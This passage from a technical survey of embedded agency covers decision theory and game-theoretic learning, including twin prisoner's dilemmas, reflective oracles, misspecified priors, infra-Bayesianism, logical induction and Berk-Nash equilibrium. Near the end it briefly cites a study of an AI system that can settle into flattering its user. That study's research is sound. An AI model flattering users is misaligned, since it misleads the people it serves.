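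Catt and colleagues conjectured that only exotic classes violate the condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this for Solomonoff mixtures. For any fixed number *k* of planning steps, the agent never converges to a best response in some computable environment, given some programming language for measuring simplicity, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth. The proof uses a language that makes the agent confidently expect to go "up" in every round, even after it has gone "down" *k* times in a row. The agent therefore expects to abandon any detour longer than *k* steps, however large the reward. The theorem does not show that every language causes this failure. An agent can avoid the problem by planning further ahead as time passes, so that *k* grows without limit.

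### When actions go wrong

Planning further ahead requires an agent to trust its future self, which is a mistake if something can interfere with its actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to such a room on the assumption that this time it will follow its plan. Suppose a successful visit is worth 0.8, staying outside is worth 0.5, and past visits were worth only 0.2 because the robot malfunctioned. AIXI would compare 0.8 with 0.5 and go in, while an agent that predicts its own behaviour would learn to expect 0.2 from a visit and stay outside.

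Wyeth's proposed agent uses a single mixture for the entire sequence of actions and observations. It combines Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, because without the oracle the agent's own actions might be too complex for its mixture to learn. In each round it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, given the history and the fact that it took that action. This rule is called evidential decision theory. The agent does not correct for every kind of interference. For example, if something always swaps two of its actions, the agent selects the one it wants to happen, and the other happens instead.

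Wyeth also tried to prove that such an agent does nearly as well as a full planner if it is almost certain that it will keep using the same method. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The problem is that the agent can undervalue actions it never takes. For example, the agent on the island may be 99 per cent sure that it will follow its usual method, which keeps it on land. But if it imagines having jumped, it has to discard that hypothesis, so its forecast of whether it would swim depends entirely on the other 1 per cent.

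### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a general theory of agents that predict their own actions and observations together. Each hypothesis is a universe λ, which assigns a probability to every history of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. A universe therefore gives the probability λ(*a*|*h*) of the agent's next action *a* and the probability λ(*e*|*ha*) of the resulting observation and reward *e*, where *h* is the history so far. The agent's mixture ρ is the weighted average of these universes.

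An ordinary Bayesian changes the weights only when he observes something. Here the agent's own action also changes them:

*w*(λ|*ha*) = *w*(λ|*h*) · λ(*a*|*h*)/ρ(*a*|*h*).

To choose a strategy, the agent replaces ρ's forecasts of its own actions with a candidate strategy, keeps the forecasts ρ(*e*|*ha*) of what follows, and looks for the candidate with the highest value, called an embedded best response. This requires ρ to give every finite history positive probability, because the agent must consider what would follow from actions it is almost sure not to take.

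Whether this makes a difference depends on the prior. If every universe's weight is the product of a weight for the agent's strategy and a weight for its environment, the agent's actions reveal nothing about the environment, and it acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian. Otherwise the two are linked, and the strength of the link between a strategy π and an environment ν is

log [*w*(λ) / (*w*(π)*w*(ν))].

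A preference for simplicity creates such links. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe needs to include it only once. Two unrelated programs of that length would take about 2,000 bits to describe, so the universe with the copies gets a far higher prior weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that every Solomonoff prior links strategies and environments, whichever programming language defines simplicity, and that some of the links are arbitrarily strong.

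A result in Wyeth's post seems to suggest the opposite. With a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures like Self-AIXI's dominate each other, so an agent of either kind can learn to predict whatever the other can. But the constants in the dominance bounds can be tiny, so the two agents may still disagree strongly about what an action they never take would reveal. That disagreement can determine the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

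### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players play a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Player 1 assigns probability α to the hypothesis that player 2 is an exact copy of him. Otherwise, he believes her strategy is drawn independently from the same prior as his own, and that a strategy drawn from this prior cooperates with probability *q*.

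If he cooperates, he expects her to cooperate with probability α + (1 − α)*q*. If he defects, the probability is (1 − α)*q*, because a copy would have defected too. His expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3α + 3(1 − α)*q*

defect: 1 + 3(1 − α)*q*.

Cooperation is better whenever α is above 1/3, whatever *q* is. If he is certain that she is a copy, he compares 3 with 1. Under causal decision theory, he ignores what his choice reveals and counts only what it causes, so he gives her cooperation the same probability, *q*, whichever action he considers. For α = *q* = 0.5, the two methods lead to opposite choices.

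| Method | Action | Chance that she cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Cooperate | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Evidential | Defect | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Causal | Cooperate | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal | Defect | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Copies can also learn that they are alike. Let the players repeat the game, care only about the current round, and start with α = 0.1. They have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, though they do not know this in advance. Both begin by defecting. Suppose that, against an opponent who defects, half of the prior's weight is on strategies that defect in round 1, a quarter on those that defect in the first two rounds, and an eighth on those that defect in the first three. After three mutual defections, the probability that the other player is a copy has risen to

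0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 · 1/8) ≈ 0.47.

After two rounds the probability is only about 0.31, still below the 1/3 needed for cooperation, so the players defect three times and cooperate from round 4 on. If at least 2/9 of the prior's weight were on strategies that never stop defecting against a defector, the probability would never exceed 1/3, and both players would defect forever.

A causal decision theorist objects that player 1's choice has no effect on his twin. She has either cooperated or not, and in both cases he gets 1 more by defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, where its action really is an intervention. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it predicts. If the agent treats its choice as an outside intervention, it ignores evidence about similar agents and predicts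 them less accurately.

The reply is a good argument for using one's own behaviour as evidence, but does not fully answer the objection. A causal decision theorist can accept that player 1's cooperation is evidence that his twin will cooperate and still deny that this gives him a reason to cooperate. The players cannot settle the question by observation, because once both cooperate in every round, neither learns what would have happened if he alone had defected.

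An ordinary Bayesian who does not know the rules of the game can also cooperate with his twin, if he gives enough weight to an environment that copies his moves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this belief is false, since his move does not cause hers. The embedded player behaves the same way without the false belief. In every universe he considers, the players choose independently given the history, and only his uncertainty about which universe he is in connects their moves.

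### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, so these players need a different solution concept. An ε-subjective embedded equilibrium is the approximate subjective equilibrium from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, except that each player's strategy is an embedded best response to his own mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that in a known repeated game, for every ε > 0, there is a round after which the players' remaining strategies and beliefs form such an equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε.

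The proof assumes that each player's mixture dominates the true universe. This requirement is unusual because the true universe contains the player himself, whose strategy depends on his prior. If he changes the prior, he also changes the universe that it must dominate.

In an embedded equilibrium, the players know one another's strategies and agree on what an untaken action would reveal. A shared distribution over the permitted universes expresses this agreement. For example, it might include only universes in which twins act alike. Mutual cooperation is then an embedded equilibrium, since a twin who considers defecting infers that the other would defect too, which would leave him with 1 instead of 3. If the shared distribution holds the other players' strategies fixed, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. The twins cannot reason this way in a correlated equilibrium, because a player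 who disobeys the umpire does not expect this to change what the other player does.

Kalai and Lehrer showed that each subjective equilibrium of a known repeated game has a Nash equilibrium that produces the same play. The analogous result fails for agents that must also predict themselves, because some subjective embedded equilibria have no corresponding embedded equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves convergence to embedded equilibrium only for players who share the same mixture.

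In unknown games the subjective concept rules out very little, since suitable dogmatic beliefs can support any deterministic strategies. Evidential reasoning may make such beliefs harder to escape, because an embedded agent may take its willingness to try a new action as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

### The reflective universal inductor

To predict universes that contain other agents like itself, an embedded agent needs a mixture that includes those universes. A reflective oracle can provide one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its programs write out the whole history of a universe as a string of bits. They can query an oracle about whether, after a given history, the mixture gives the next bit *b* a probability above *p*. The mixture is the weighted average of all these programs, including those that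 query the oracle about the mixture. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only in the borderline case. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior with positive weights.

The inductor and a reflective oracle differ in how they treat programs that never answer. Suppose a mixture contains two programs, each with weight 1/2. One outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and the other runs forever without output. The inductor assigns probability 0.3 to the output 1 and 0.2 to the output 0, leaving 0.5 unassigned. An agent can interpret this 0.5 as the chance that its universe, itself included, ceases to exist. Once a bit appears, the program that runs forever drops out of the mixture.

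A reflective oracle might complete the silent program so that it always outputs 1. The mixture would then give 1 a probability of 0.8, and after a 1 the silent program would have 62.5 per cent of the posterior weight (0.5/0.8). The inductor is therefore closer to Solomonoff's original mixture. But this advantage is mainly conceptual, because completion does not affect the convergence theorem or the bound on prediction errors.

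One drawback of the inductor is that its oracle answers queries about one particular mixture, so all agents that use it must have the same prior. Another is that before writing each bit, a program must calculate a limit on its number of queries without consulting the oracle, and then keep to that limit.

Unlimited queries cause trouble because they allow a program to repeat a query until the answer is yes and then output 1. If the oracle answers yes with any positive probability, the program almost surely outputs 1. If that probability is zero, the program never outputs anything, so its chance of outputting 1 jumps from 1 to 0. Fixed-point arguments of the kind used for reflective oracles do not allow such jumps. With a reflective oracle the jump is harmless, because a program that never outputs anything can be completed in any way, including as one that always outputs 1.

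The limit on queries prevents agents from planning exactly over an infinite future, but they can still plan a finite number of steps ahead with a small error. If the number of steps grows without limit and the error tends to zero, their play approaches the kind of subjective equilibrium that embedded agents reach in unknown games.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
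| Question it answers | Does this program output 1 with probability above *p*? | Does the mixture give the next bit *b* a probability above *p*? |
| Programs that never answer | The oracle assigns their missing probability to outputs | They add nothing to the forecast |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Queries | Unlimited | Limited for each bit of output |
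| Planning | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |
| Uniqueness | Uncountably many oracles exist | Unknown for a given prior |

Both constructions require all agents to share one oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether one construction could combine the inductor's treatment of silent programs with the freedom over priors and planning that the reflective oracle allows.

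## What if no hypothesis in the prior is true?

The results for Bayesian players and Thompson samplers assume that the prior gives some weight to the truth. Outside game theory, this assumption is called realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that an agent inside the world it reasons about cannot normally satisfy this assumption. A complete model of that world would include a complete model of the agent, which would already be as big as the agent. Two players of equal size have the same difficulty modeling each other.

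A single learner who assumes realizability (that its prior contains the true environment) may be wrong, but the assumption is at least consistent. Nachbar's theorem showed that the assumption can be inconsistent in a game.

An agent can sometimes identify a process that it cannot simulate. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* imagined a device that receives a map of who knows whom and reports the size of either the largest group of mutual acquaintances or the largest group of mutual strangers. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large maps, but an agent can find out which one the device reports by giving it a map in which all *n* people know each other. The device will report *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class we could specify and learn in practice is likely to contain an exact description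 of the real world.

### Confident, wrong and changing sides

The bound on a mixture's extra logarithmic loss, compared with any hypothesis in it, doesn't require realizability, so it holds even if every hypothesis is false. But the bound is little help if all the hypotheses predict badly.

Suppose player 2 in matching pennies shows one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Player 1 considers only two hypotheses, a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 and one that lands heads with probability 1/3, and gives them equal weight at the start. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, and each tail halves them.

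| Round | Heads so far | Tails so far | Player 1's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 8 to 1 for the heads coin |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 32 to 1 for the tails coin |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 2,048 to 1 for the heads coin |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | about 2 million to 1 for the tails coin |

He becomes more and more certain, first of one false hypothesis and then of the other. After round 31 he shows heads and loses the next 11 rounds. Over the first 63 rounds his forecasting loss is about 59 bits, which is within one bit of the better hypothesis's loss, as the bound guarantees for a prior weight of 1/2. Somebody who always forecast 1/2 would have lost 63 bits, and somebody who knew the pattern would have lost none. Adding more hypotheses of the same kind doesn't help. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses this sequence for a learner who considers every bias possible, and that learner's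 forecasts also keep swinging.

False hypotheses can also trap a player whose actions determine what he sees. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens to a Thompson sampler with two models of two slot machines. The figures below are average payoffs, with normally distributed noise of variance 1.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
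| Truth | 1 | 2 |
| First player's models | 1 or 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Second player's models | 3 or 0 | 1 or 4 |

The first player believes that the averages for machines 1 and 2 are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 2. Each model is right about the machine it predicts to be better, so playing that machine confirms the model. The player eventually settles on one machine, and with positive probability it is machine 1, the worse one. The second player believes that the averages are either 3 and 1 or 0 and 4. Each of these models overestimates the machine it predicts to be better, so playing that machine shifts weight to the other model, and the player switches back and forth forever. In both cases the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

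Players with reflective oracles still need realizability, and the oracles provide it only among players who share the same one. A player who faces someone with a different oracle may again have only false hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with such an oracle still need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

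A player who cannot describe his opponent completely may still know something about her. Suppose player 1 knows that player 2 always shows heads in odd rounds, but knows nothing about how she chooses in even ones. He can represent this with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Here the set contains every distribution under which she always shows heads in odd rounds. If he shows heads in odd rounds and tosses a coin in even ones, he wins three quarters of the rounds on average, however complicated her program is.

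Such a hypothesis can be true without being complete, but the player needs a rule for acting on it. Preparing for the worst distribution in one big set is too cautious. Suppose there are ten rounds, and one machine pays 0.1 per round while another pays either 0 every round or 1 every round. The second machine's worst case is 0, so a player who maximises the worst-case payoff never tries it.

The Bayes-Savage proposal, an early attempt to solve the grain of truth problem with incomplete hypotheses, instead uses Savage's minimax regret rule. For each distribution in the set, a strategy's regret is the gap between its expected reward and the most the player could have expected had he known that distribution. He chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Never trying the second machine risks a regret of 10 − 1 = 9, while trying it once and leaving if it pays nothing risks only 0.1.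 The player has to choose his whole strategy in advance, because reapplying the rule after each observation can lead him to abandon his plan. The proposal defines a universal prior over incomplete hypotheses that programs can express. Its game-theoretic guarantees, including convergence to Nash equilibrium under suitable conditions, were unproved hopes for later work.

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on learning theory and AI alignment, goes back to using the worst case, but separately within each hypothesis. The player has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, each of which is a credal set. In the example, "always 0" and "always 1" are separate hypotheses. If they have equal weight, trying the second machine once is worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 5.45, compared with 1 for never trying it.

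*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the decision rule with a bet against an opponent called Omega. The answers to two yes-or-no questions are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict the player, picks one question to ask. The player may decline or bet on an answer, winning 1.1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong.

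A Bayesian always bets. Whatever single distribution he holds, one of the two answers has probability at least 1/2 once he hears the question, so he expects at least 0.5 · 1.1 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.05. But his planned answers are both right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks a question that he will get wrong, so his true average is

0.25 · 1.1 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.475.

An infra-Bayesian's credal set includes every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Any fixed pair of bets has a worst case of −0.475, and declining is worth 0, so she declines.

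She can do better than declining if she may toss a coin that Omega cannot predict. A random answer is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, which guarantees her 0.05 on average. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that randomising can raise the worst-case value when beliefs are credal sets, whereas a Bayesian never gains from it. Declining is the right choice only if Omega can predict the coin too.

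### What the worst case guarantees

The main theorems concern repeated choices in which the possible responses to an action are the same in every round. Let V\* be the highest reward per round that a player could guarantee if he knew which hypothesis was true, but not which distribution in its credal set he would face. His regret after T rounds is

R = T · V\* − E[total reward].

Kosoy proved that an agent can keep its regret growing no faster than about √T for a large class of hypotheses that constrain average outcomes by linear equations. In one of the thesis's examples, a city sets its traffic lights without knowing how many residents will drive to the beach and how many to the cinema. The city can learn the average total and prepare for the worst split. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an algorithm that achieves this rate in polynomial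 time for one special case. They also showed that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

This approach weakens realizability but still requires some credal set in the player's class to contain the truth. The player can always include the hypothesis that anything may happen, but it guarantees him little. In the prisoner's dilemma it guarantees him only 1 per round, so if he earns 1 per round he has no regret by this standard, even if his opponent would have been willing to cooperate.

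Critics often object that infra-Bayesians are too pessimistic, because what we cannot predict doesn't usually turn out as badly as possible. Defenders reply that the player assumes the worst only about what no hypothesis in the prior describes. If a more specific hypothesis is true, he can learn it and benefit from it. The reply is sound, but it depends on the class of hypotheses containing useful ones. Some sceptics suspect that useful hypotheses about the real world would still need an unmanageable amount of detail.

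### Haggling

An informal argument suggests that players with incomplete hypotheses might learn to cooperate. Each player knows his own rewards and starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the other player. Each hypothesis is a small state machine that specifies which replies are possible for each of its states and each of the player's actions, but not how probable those replies are.

1. Discard every hypothesis that the other player's moves have contradicted.
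2. Among the rest, find those with the highest guaranteed value, and draw one according to the prior.
3. Play the best strategy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then start again.

The list always includes the hypothesis "anything may happen", so the player never runs out of hypotheses. If some hypothesis on the list is true and the player can always get back to the starting state, then in the limit of extreme patience, the player's expected reward is provably at least that hypothesis's value.

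In the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with the hypothesis that they can earn 4 by defecting against someone who cooperates. Both defect, both hypotheses fail, and the players turn to less ambitious ones. Demands of 3.5 each are impossible, since no outcome gives the players more than 6 in total. Demands of 3 each are compatible, and so are demands of 3.2 for player 1 and 2.4 for player 2, which are met if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects in one round out of five.

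Even if their demands are compatible, the players also have to begin cooperating at the same time. The argument relies on "password" hypotheses, such as "after I play this particular sequence of 20 moves, she will cooperate for as long as I do". Any move she makes before the sequence ends is consistent with the hypothesis. If he finishes his sequence but she hasn't finished hers, her next defection refutes his hypothesis and he tries another. If both finish at the same time, they cooperate from then on, and neither sees evidence against their own hypothesis. There are about a million sequences of 20 moves, so the players have many chances to finish together.

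This leads to the conjecture that two-player haggling ends either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one player getting the minimax value and the other best-responding. The players need not share a prior or an oracle, which is an advantage over the earlier solution. But both priors must give enough weight to passwords of varied lengths, and both players must use this optimistic learning rule. Players must also always be able to return to the start, which excludes grim triggers.

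If one player has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other, he lowers his demands too quickly, and in the prisoner's dilemma both will probably end up defecting. With three players, even similar priors can lead to waste. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the demands are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get nothing. If everyone starts at 3 and lowers their demands at the same speed, Alice and Bob stop at 2, although (3, 3, 1) would be better for all three.

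### Beliefs that no trader can exploit

A player might have his opponent's program among his hypotheses and still not know what it will do, because running it takes too long. Bayesian theory does not account for this kind of ignorance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior about mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities can swing wildly as new proofs arrive.

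Logical induction, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the requirement of a true hypothesis with a condition on bets. It treats probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. No trader who runs in polynomial time may be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the statements are "her program shows heads in round *n*", half of them are true, and their price stays at 0.3. A trader who buys one share at a time gains 0.2 per share on average, so his profits grow without limit, which violates the condition.

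An algorithm can compute such prices. Each day it considers a growing list of traders and searches for prices at which their combined trades cannot gain more than a negligible amount. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist, and the algorithm only needs to approximate them.

This guarantee is weaker than accurate prediction, so it is compatible with the diagonal argument. Player 2 can compute today's price and show tails whenever the price of heads is at least 1/2, and heads otherwise. The price then tends to 1/2 and is still wrong about every move, but no trader can profit from the error, because traders must respond continuously to prices and so cannot switch sides exactly at 1/2.

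The theorems concern beliefs and do not imply that players who act on these beliefs reach a Nash equilibrium. Bets about the results of an action that nobody takes are never settled, so traders cannot correct mistakes about those results. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Demski and Garrabrant answer this kind of complaint by arguing that idealised theories are meant to explain good reasoning and that nobody needs to run them.

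### Equilibrium among false models

Economists have a solution concept for players whose models are all wrong. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014; published in 2016), each player has a set of models of how outcomes depend on her actions. A Berk-Nash equilibrium meets two conditions: each player's strategy is optimal given her belief, and her belief gives weight only to the models that fit best. The best-fitting models minimise

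K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(*x*) · D(*x*, θ),

where σ(*x*) is the probability that she takes action *x*, and D(*x*, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outcomes after *x* and the forecast of model θ. The fit depends on her own behaviour, because she gets more data about the actions she takes more often.

In their example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that sales equal *a* − *b* · price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, both outside those ranges.

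| Price charged | A best-fitting model | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 · price | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | 35 − 3.3 · price | 56.8 | 20 |
| 2 with probability 35/36 | 40 − 3.33 · price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Data from either price make the other look better. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) credits Nyarko with showing in 1991 that behaviour can cycle for this reason. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the last row, where the two prices look equally good, although the low price actually earns 68 and the high price 20.

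Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite game has a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the players' models satisfy mild regularity conditions. If the players learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour converges, the limit is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The convergence result assumes small random changes to payoffs and players who maximise only their current reward. If the models include the truth and the data determine a single forecast for every action, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

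False models can also be harmless. Players who believe that their opponents choose actions with fixed probabilities are wrong while both are still learning, because the opponents' behavior changes. But Norman points out that if they come to coordinate in a coordination game, repeating the same action is optimal and consistent with their beliefs.

The theory does not guarantee convergence, and players who look only one round ahead cannot sustain cooperation with a grim trigger. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the concept to an AI system that can flatter its user or be honest. If the system's model is false, both behaviours can be stable, or neither, in which case the system alternates between them. If the model is correct, exactly one is stable, except in a tie.

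Berk-Nash players also never suspect that all their models might be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) observes that only the outside analyst considers this possibility, and proposes a more general equilibrium in which the players can take it into account. But Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lanzani that an agent who knows its model may be false can still end up cycling between actions.
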